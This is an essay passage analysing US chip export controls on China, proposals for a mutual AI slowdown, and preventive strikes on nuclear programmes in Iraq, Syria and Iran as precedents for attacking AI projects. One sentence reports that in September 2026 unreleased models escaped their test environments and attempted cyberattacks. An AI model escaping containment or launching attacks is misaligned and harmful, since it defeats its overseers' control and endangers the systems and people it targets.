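China's retaliation hurt others besides the United States, whereas the decision rule in the first section assumed that only the state that acts suffers retaliation. Paul Triolo, another of DigiChina's specialists, argues that each round of controls and retaliation does more damage to private firms, allies and supply chains. For example, a carmaker that needs magnets may be in a country that had no say in the affiliates rule.

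### A public good or an American lead?

If the controls slow Chinese AI, they provide a public good to the states that fear it. But the Biden administration's stated aim, as Bauerle Danzman summarises it, was to keep "as large a lead as possible" over China in critical technologies, and only one country can have the lead. Controls that slow China while American companies race ahead may be no help to a state that fears superintelligence in anyone's hands.

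Some details of the controls also point to national advantage. The November 2026 rule exempts qualifying American-owned companies from the new licence requirement in the five added countries, so an American data-centre operator in Malaysia may get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption may be sensible if American owners are less likely to give Chinese customers access, but it also benefits American companies commercially.

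The controls therefore look like a joint product, with the lead as the private gain g. To apply the rule with invented numbers, suppose that no other state would step in if the United States held back, so w is 0. Suppose also that the protection from the controls is worth 20 to the United States (qb), the lead is worth 40, lost sales and administration cost 30, and retaliation costs 10. The left side is 20 + 40 = 60 and the right side is 30 + 10 = 40, so the United States acts. Without the lead, the left side would be 20 and the United States would not act.

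If the U.S. government takes a share of the revenue from chip sales, a ban also costs it that income, and c rises to 40. If China also shows that it can cut off rare earths, r rises to 25. The right side is now 65, and the United States loosens its controls, although Chinese AI is as dangerous as before.

This fits the suspension of the affiliates rule well. It also fits the H20 deal, since, as Chatham House observed, a 15 per cent levy does not reduce any security risk the chips pose. It fits the H200 decision less well. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes that decision to fear of trade disruption, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Trump had already won the trade truce in October without offering any chips, and got nothing visible from China when he offered them six weeks later. Jake Sullivan,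 Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Revenue and Nvidia's lobbying probably explain the decision better than a desire for trade peace does.

The loosening has two other possible explanations. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban speeds up China's effort to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones. An official who believed this could approve the H200 to protect the American lead. Bauerle Danzman, drawing on the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, offers a less flattering account, in which a central purpose of the administration's deals is to enrich people close to the president. If that is right, the relevant g is that of the people who decide, not the country's, and a rule that treats a state as a single actor will sometimes mispredict its behaviour.

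The November 2026 tightening shows that retaliation does not always deter. On 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported, and the rule took effect two days later. American politics and beliefs about AI had both changed. Rhodium describes a growing argument in Washington over recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. If the first country to achieve this gains a decisive lead, the danger from a Chinese project (b) and the benefit of staying ahead (g) would both be larger than officials assumed in 2025. Because both would rise together, the tightening can't show which of them motivated the United States.

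### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

China still makes far fewer advanced chips than it wants. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. It calls chip shortages the biggest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

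Chinese firms can also use chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad, so their disadvantage in computing power is smaller than Huawei's output suggests. Rhodium compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and projected the ratio under two American policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter policy, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which the November rule left in place.

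| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls give the United States a bigger advantage in every column. But the comparison assumes that the controls don't affect the growth of China's chip industry, and Huang argues that they make it grow. If looser controls would leave the industry weak and tighter ones would make it strong, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and the United States would have given up the sales without any lasting gain.

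Some evidence against Huang suggests that sales might not have kept China dependent for long. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's drive to make its own chips long predates the American restrictions, and Beijing held up purchases of H200 chips even when they were available. But Beijing did so after three years of controls had given it good reason to distrust American suppliers.

If recursive self-improvement gives someone a decisive lead in 2027 or 2028, the difference between seven times and twelve times may matter a great deal, regardless of what China's factories can make by 2030. If AI keeps improving gradually, the last two columns matter more.

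America's advantage in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. In May 2026 CSIS put the American lead in frontier models at months, not years. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies have reported Chinese developers doing this to their models, and chip controls do little to prevent it. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That may well be true, but controls can still delay the follower. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China could have bought every chip it wanted since 2022, so estimates of the delay are partly guesswork. In the terms of the rule, the controls have a low q if success means stopping the Chinese project, and a much higher q if success means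 delaying it by some months.

### Using the threat of throttling to win a mutual slowdown

In September 2026, after unreleased models at American companies escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. The following month, Goldstein and Salib (2026) proposed a way to bring China into a slowdown in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling if it wants a mutual slowdown. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would forgo throttling China if China agreed to pace its AI development.

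This would put pressure on China for a different purpose. The controls since 2022 have slowed only China, and the United States has benefited by keeping its lead. Under a mutual slowdown, the United States would have to give up at least the prospect of a permanent lead, and all states would share the main benefit, a lower risk from everyone's AI. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the United States is less willing to make sacrifices for that kind of benefit.

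A threat that works spares the United States the losses of a ban. Suppose a mutual slowdown is worth 60 to the United States, it would lose 50 by throttling, and China is as likely to give in as to refuse. The threat then has an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 25, since the United States has to carry it out only if China refuses. But once China has refused, the United States can no longer gain the 60 and would still lose 50 by throttling. It would rather back down unless throttling would slow Chinese AI enough to justify that loss by itself, and China can work this out in advance. A government that has sold exceptions to its own controls for 15 and 25 per cent of the revenue will have trouble convincing anyone that it would carry out the threat.

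China can also retaliate with export controls of its own, as it did with rare earths. Triolo calls escalating to de-escalate a "dead end" because it causes wide damage without creating stable leverage. He thinks those who want more escalation underestimate how long the United States will depend on Chinese rare earths.

Threats may also confirm the belief, already held by many in China, that American talk of a slowdown is a way to contain China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes experts who see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as containment. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" on the same day that Trump rejected a slowdown (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal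 With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing about nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Goldstein and Salib's insistence on a mutual deal partly answers this suspicion, but China would have to believe that the United States would keep its side once the threat had worked.

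Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the opposite order. The United States would first pause its own AI research to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. It would try to slow China down only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race. This avoids opening with a threat, but leaves the United States exposed while it waits. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) insists that Washington must get serious about Chinese restraint if it wants to slow its own AI development. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that those who fear losing the race in this way misread China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, pausing first would be less risky.

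Neither order solves the problem of keeping the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause by two leading AI powers, finds that both benefit from mutual restraint, but that mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The pause lasts only while each side would still have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead. The threat of throttling might bring China to sign, but it would not give either country more time to respond if the other cheated.

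## Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941: which states strike

The closest precedents for a strike on an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. Like AI projects, nuclear programmes may have civilian uses and may make their owners much stronger once they succeed.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They define an attack as a state's use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, intended to delay the bomb. This includes wartime raids but excludes killing a scientist at home. Their later count, which runs to 2007, includes 16 attacks.

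### Strikes and near misses

Most of the attacks came during wars. British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked Germany's heavy water supply in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944. Iran hit Iraq's Osiraq reactor days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, then struck one more in 1993 and, alongside Britain, another in 1998. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) re-examines the record and finds only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

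Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also describes attacks that states seriously considered but did not carry out. The table lists the main ones before 2000 and adds whether the two countries had already fought each other.

| State | Programme | When | Had they fought? | Possible partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | early 1960s | Yes | Taiwan |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Yes | Soviet Union |
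| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No | United States |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Yes | Israel |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Yes | None reported |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | Yes | None reported |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Yes | South Korea |

Six of the seven pairs had fought each other. A state's size seems to affect mainly how far away it considers attacking, since the two superpowers considered attacks on other continents while nearly every other state considered attacking programmes in its own region. A state also needs a minimum of military strength. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which had reason to fear a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities by itself.

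States that wanted a programme destroyed often asked another state for help but usually did not get it. Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq to Iran in 1977, but Iran was not interested. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa, also without success. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona plant in 1981, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, and Bush declined. A k-group seems hard to assemble in peacetime even when it needs only two members. A refusal also lowers w, the chance that someone else will act. Israel responded to Bush's refusal by bombing the reactor itself, but Libya and the Soviet Union dropped their plans.

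### What raises the odds of an attack

In the statistical analysis, a state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it had a history of violent conflict with the country building the bomb, if that country's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps treat all three as signs of how threatening the bomb would be in that country's hands. Leaders tend to expect an autocrat, who answers to no courts or legislature, to be quicker to use a bomb or threaten to use it. Every strike in the record hit a country that was not a democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built the bomb or considered it.

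These results suggest that exposure matters more than size. They fit Walt's account of threat, especially the part about hostile intentions, and explain why a state may tolerate one unfriendly country's programme and bomb another's. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

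FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a robust standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.006. If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, a one-unit rise in the measure of past conflict multiplies by about 17 the odds that a state attacks a programme or seriously considers doing so. That would raise a 1 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 99) to about 15 per cent (odds of 17 to 99).

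The true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 124 times the odds, so the chance in the example could be anything from 2 to 56 per cent. In 2020 a team reran the original data and code and got the same coefficient. This rules out a calculation error but does not test the result on new cases, of which there are few.

The prevalence of wartime strikes is a bigger problem, because it suggests another explanation for the same coefficient. Countries that have fought each other are more likely to be fighting now, and a state already at war can bomb a reactor with little extra effort or retaliation, because its aircraft are already flying and the enemy is already hitting back as hard as it can. The Iranian jets that struck Osiraq in 1980 were on their way home from another raid. Past conflict may therefore predict attacks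 partly because c and r, the costs of acting and of retaliation, are low, as well as because b, the loss from a rival's success, is high. A state deciding whether to break the peace over an AI project would not have these lower costs.

### Whether fear of retaliation deters

Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that concern about international condemnation does not appear to deter them either. States will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. If the same were true of AI, a rival could not protect its data centres by threatening to retaliate.

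The individual cases give that conclusion less support. Fuhrmann recounts that American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. India called off its raid on Pakistan partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Bush wrote that the US Air Force could easily have destroyed the Syrian reactor, but that bombing it without warning or justification would have caused "severe blowback".

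The cases and the statistics could both be right if retaliation and threat tend to rise together. Suppose w and g are zero in the rule and an attack has an even chance of success. A state would lose 100 if a weakly armed neighbour got the bomb, and would lose 40 by attacking, including 10 from retaliation. A better-armed neighbour is more frightening, so b is 140, but the loss from retaliation rises to 30 and the total loss from attacking to 60. The state comes out 10 ahead by attacking either neighbour (50 − 40 or 70 − 60). Retaliation has tripled without changing the decision, and a researcher who could measure the fear only roughly might conclude that retaliation has no effect.

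The study also counts states that only considered an attack. Considering a raid requires almost nothing of a government, so a high r need not stop it from asking its air force for a plan, though it may stop it from carrying the plan out. India approved a strike and cancelled it at the last minute. The study counts this as support for the threat theory, but it is also a fair example of deterrence.

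The main analysis leaves out nuclear-armed targets, which could retaliate hardest. Fuhrmann discusses these cases separately. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed, but a large coalition was already bombing Iraq. Sobek, Foster and Robison also found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. A great power with an AI project would already have nuclear weapons, so the finding that retaliation doesn't deter is very weak evidence about the chance of an attack on its data centres.

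### Sudden shifts and hidden programmes

A history of conflict changes slowly, so it cannot easily explain why a state attacks in one year and not the year before. Other research starts from the change in power that a weapon would bring. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make, and not from economic growth that happens anyway. A government that expects an attack can choose not to invest, which complicates the common view that such a shift is enough to cause a preventive war.

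Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb would let its owner extract concessions worth 40 from a rival, and that the rival could certainly destroy the programme but would lose 25 by striking. If the rival can see everything, it will strike as soon as work begins, so the would-be builder doesn't waste its money by starting, and there is peace. If the builder can hide the work, it may try to finish a weapon before the rival finds out. The rival then has to act on suspicion, and gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. If it puts the chance at 70 per cent, it strikes, despite a 30 per cent chance that no programme exists.

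A strong state can usually attack at lower cost than a weak one, so it should need less evidence before it strikes. If the strike in the example cost 10 instead of 25, the rival would attack on any suspicion above 25 per cent. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, fits this prediction well.

In this theory, both exposure and size matter, because the state with the most to lose from the shift has the most reason to strike, and military strength reduces what it would lose by attacking. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) treats adversaries directly threatened by a programme as the most likely to consider a preventive attack, but also considers which side nuclear powers would take. A nuclear-armed protector can raise r even for an attack on a small country.

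Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the question of timing. In their model, a programme passes through an early stage and a late one, and the watching state occasionally gets intelligence about which stage it has reached. News that the programme is still in the early stage delays an attack. Without news, the watching state grows more suspicious and may eventually attack, sometimes by mistake, when the programme has not advanced. It attacks sooner if it expects a larger shift in power or smaller losses from war.

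To test the model, they used American intelligence estimates and counted a programme as near success when the earliest likely date for a bomb was at most four years away. Contrary to earlier studies, they found that a programme's progress, and what intelligence agencies believed about it, explained most outcomes. They also removed three cases from the list of attacks, a noticeable share of such a small number. They dropped the American-led strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because the targets were inactive and the aim was to punish Iraq, and Pakistan's 1984 plan because Pakistan meant it only as retaliation for an Indian attack.

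A state that waits for better intelligence risks striking too late to delay a rival's programme. The strikes that delayed nuclear programmes came well before a bomb was imminent, when the attacker had the least proof to show the world, and even those delays were modest. This trade-off may be worse for an AI project, because outsiders would have to judge how capable the models in a data centre are as well as whether the data centre exists.

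### Presidents who saw the same threat differently

Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* that a state's fear depends on its leader, whereas all these theories assume it follows from the state's situation. Leaders bring beliefs about nuclear weapons into office, and Whitlark uses archives to trace how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers applied those beliefs to programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria.

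Kennedy and Johnson make the best comparison, because they faced the same Chinese programme within a year of each other. According to Volpe's summary of an earlier article by Whitlark (*Article Review 91*, 2018), Kennedy had long believed that the spread of the bomb would be catastrophic and that China would be very hard to deter, and he had officials study military options. Johnson was less alarmed and did not pursue them. In Whitlark's account, leaders do not consider force when they are both fairly relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and convinced that the particular country can be deterred. The comparison supports neither size nor exposure as the explanation, because the United States was as large and as exposed to China under Johnson as under Kennedy. The two presidents differed in their own estimates of b.

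Volpe is not fully persuaded. Kennedy had already ordered the studies, so Johnson may have read them and decided it was too late to act. A committee Johnson appointed did examine the use of force after China's test. Pessimism about proliferation was close to dogma among later American officials, so presidents' lack of concern about it can hardly be the main reason preventive strikes are rare. The first President Bush's administration ruled out force against North Korea, even though two of its senior defence officials, Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, were well-known pessimists.

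The coding of which leaders "considered" force is also shaky. Whitlark counts leaders only if they engaged part of the national security apparatus and asked for feasibility studies, and lists George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria. But Bush's memoir describes weighing the raid and rejecting it. A researcher with a looser definition could count that as serious consideration, and the archives that might settle such questions are still closed in many other countries.

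### Attacks since 2000

The original data end in 2000, before Israel's strikes on Syria and Iran. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it, and because its facilities were scattered and some might be secret. Both countries have since attacked Iran. The Israeli attack still fits the theory, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire in 2024, but the American one fits less well. Kunal Singh, writing for the Indian think tank ORF, notes that Debs and Monteiro had predicted military action against Iran, given its adversaries.

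Newer datasets also count assassinations and sabotage. Horschig's study of attacks from 1942 to 2023 finds that they have become more common and that assassination is the most frequent kind, ahead of air strikes and sabotage. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, which also counts captures and threats, reports that at least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national programmes, with the United States and Israel allegedly doing so most often.

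The United States has the world's most powerful military and Israel has about ten million people, so size alone cannot explain why both strike. But Israel appears so often that its policy may explain much of the pattern. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* describes a long-standing Israeli principle of denying enemies nuclear weapons regardless of distance, diplomatic fallout or expected retaliation. Other exposed states may have no such principle, and India, Egypt and South Korea all considered a strike but did not carry it out.

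## Israel's strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 it began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States has more than thirty times Israel's population and had its own reasons to dislike all three programmes, but Israel attacked first each time. Israel did not need American help against Iraq or Syria, but it did against Iran.

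### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq the Osirak reactor, officially for research. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed it would give Saddam Hussein "three, four, five bombs" within four years. Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, quote Begin's warning of another Holocaust. A few bombs could destroy most of a country as small as Israel, so Israel's loss if Iraq succeeded (b) was about as large as it could be.

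Israel tried sabotage first. Its agents damaged the reactor's cores in a French factory in 1979, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* reports that in July 1980 Begin appealed emotionally to President Carter's administration to stop shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. The American ambassador repeatedly warned Washington that Israel would otherwise attack, but President Reagan's incoming team lost or dismissed the warnings. Begin probably took the new administration's silence for consent.

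The raid itself did Israel very little harm. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s bombed the reactor in under two minutes, and every Israeli aircraft returned. Israeli military intelligence had expected only minor political consequences, while American embassies in the region feared Arab retaliation. No Arab state retaliated by force. Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months and could hardly have fought a second war.

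In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council "strongly" condemned the raid and declared Iraq entitled to redress. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States. The United States was the one state that could have punished Israel severely, but it chose not to. Reagan held back a delivery of F-16s for only two months, and in November the United States was the only country to join Israel in voting against a General Assembly resolution critical of Israel.

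Part of r, the harm from retaliation, fell on the United States, an ally that had not chosen the attack. Many Arabs presumed that it had helped with the raid, and American intelligence concluded in July that the attack had "hurt US interests" in the region. The raid had embarrassed Egypt's president, who had held a summit with Begin three days earlier, and had disrupted mediation in Lebanon on America's behalf.

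Iran, which had bombed Osirak itself the year before, was the most obvious beneficiary of Israel's raid. Saudi Arabia had reason to be grateful too, but it agreed to help pay for a new reactor. Nine years later Iraq invaded Kuwait and put an army on the Saudi border. In 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Specialists still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, and therefore whether Cheney was right.

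### Al-Kibar, 2007

In May 2007 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought the White House evidence that Syria was building a reactor of North Korean design at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Abrams recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* that American agencies confirmed this and thought the reactor was a few months from starting up. Israel could not wait long to see whether someone else would act. The Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light* explains that bombing the reactor after Syria had loaded the fuel could have sent radioactive material down the Euphrates into Iraq.

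In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to destroy Syria's reactor. "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound," he said, according to AFP's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site* (2010). The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb thank Israel* reports that at a White House meeting in June only Vice-President Cheney favoured an American strike. Bush chose instead to demand inspections and, if Syria refused, to go to the Security Council. According to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, when Bush told Olmert this on 13 July, Olmert replied that Israel would act if the United States would not.

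Bush wanted more proof than Olmert did, which does not fit Debs and Monteiro's argument that stronger states need less evidence before they strike. The CIA had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Bush also had good reason to distrust intelligence about hidden weapons.

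The model can still explain the difference, because it implies that a state with more to lose needs less evidence to act. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, so Israel could reasonably act on evidence that Bush found too weak.

Seven Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Olmert kept the raid secret so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel compelled to retaliate, according to Newsday's *10 years ago a strike worth remembering* (2017). The secrecy seems to have worked. Syria razed the ruins and denied that they had been a reactor, no Arab government commented, and only North Korea condemned the attack. An attacker can lower r by keeping quiet, but only if the target also prefers silence. Assad had reason to prefer it, because he had been hiding a reactor that Syria was obliged to declare.

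Bush wrote that the strike made up for the confidence he had lost in Israel during its 2006 war in Lebanon, the news agency JTA reported. When Israel admitted the raid in 2018, its ministers used the announcement to warn Iran, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018).

Other states benefited from the 2007 strike on Syria without contributing to it. Spector and Cohen suggest that many Arab governments were not sorry to see a secret Syrian programme set back. *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) adds that Islamist fighters in Syria's civil war had no reactor to capture, a benefit nobody could have counted on at the time of the strike.

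### Iran, June 2025

By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to the 90 per cent that weapons designers want. Israel attacked on 13 June because of this capability, whether or not Iran had decided to build a weapon. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the attack, he said that Iran could produce one within a year, perhaps within months. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that he offered no evidence that Iran had decided to do so. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, said that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

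According to Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), Israel first targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, military leaders, missile launch sites and more than a dozen nuclear scientists, whom it killed. Israel soon controlled the air, but CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain.

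On 22 June the United States sent 125 aircraft against Iranian nuclear sites, including B-2 bombers carrying 30,000-pound bombs that no other country owns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. PIR Center's *US Strikes on Iran* (2025) reports that seven B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs. The bombs hit Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles hit a third site at Isfahan.

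Iran began firing missiles and drones at Israel within hours of the first strikes. Israel, with American help, intercepted most of them, but some got through over the twelve days. Iran retaliated much less against the United States, the larger of the two attackers. It warned Washington before firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in a third country, Qatar. President Trump then announced a ceasefire.

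France's position closely resembled free riding. President Emmanuel Macron said that France shared the goal of keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons but that there was "no legality" in the American strikes. If the strikes worked, France would be safer without contributing to them or compromising its legal principles. But a government might also say this because it sincerely expected the strikes to backfire, and then it wouldn't be free riding, since it would expect no benefit from them.

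### Whether the Osirak raid bought time

A reactor can turn uranium into plutonium, which works as well in bombs as highly enriched uranium does. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made each year. The last column of the table gives the time needed to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for even a sophisticated bomb.

| Estimate by | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
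| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Begin's forecast fits the Israeli estimate, which implies that Iraq would have had enough plutonium for three to six bombs after two to four years. By the CIA's figure, it would not have had enough for one. Israeli analysts may have been more alarmed, but a state also has good reason to plan for the higher figure if it might not survive guessing too low.

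All these estimates assume that Iraq could have kept the plutonium secret, but Reiter thinks it could not. To make enough for a single bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. If Reiter is right, the raid destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb.

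Iraq also tried harder to build a bomb after the attack. Saddam brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and that ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

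Reiter does not go quite that far, because Saddam had reportedly ordered scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979. The raid also may not explain all of the growth. Enriching uranium takes far more people and machinery than running a reactor bought from France, and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade.

Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid. He points out that without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enriching uranium was slower. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak would have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Iraqi scientists had also not solved design problems that they would have faced with either material, such as how to shape the explosives that set off the bomb. Iraq would probably have had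 no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked Osirak.

How useful the delay was also depends on what happened during it. Jafar expected the uranium-enrichment centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimates that Iraq could have had material for two bombs by 1995. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before then. Begin could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait. Without that invasion, the raid might now look like the event that drove Iraq to build the bomb.

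Osirak may not be typical. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends on how advanced a country's program is. A country with a new program may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find another supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has experts and officials who want to, and the strike gives it a stronger motive.

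On this view al-Kibar was the most promising target of the three, because Syria had got its reactor design from North Korea and apparently had little else. Syria never built a bomb, but the CIA had not found the other plants that a bomb would have required, so it is hard to know how many years the raid set Syria back. Iran in 2025 was the least promising target, and it had already reacted to one attack by speeding up its programme. AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* shows that it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent five days after an explosion at Natanz in 2021.

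### How far the June 2025 strikes set Iran back

Officials disagreed widely about the damage in the first weeks.

| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | late June | Programme set back "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 29 June | Iran could resume enrichment within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Ability to build weapons set back "by many years" |
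| President Trump | 29 June | Programme "obliterated" |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, since Iran might restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to replace its large plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had little information, and CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that the agency had low confidence in its assessment. Trump and the Israeli commission had an obvious interest in reporting success, which makes the lower American figures more credible than they would be from a critic.

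Later evidence favours the longer estimates for the plants. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso used satellite images from November 2025 and found that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant quantities, and had made minimal progress in rebuilding. But Iran was still working on a tunnel complex near Natanz that neither attacker had visibly hit. It had also reopened one of the tunnels at Isfahan and put up thick barriers that seem meant to keep out cruise missiles.

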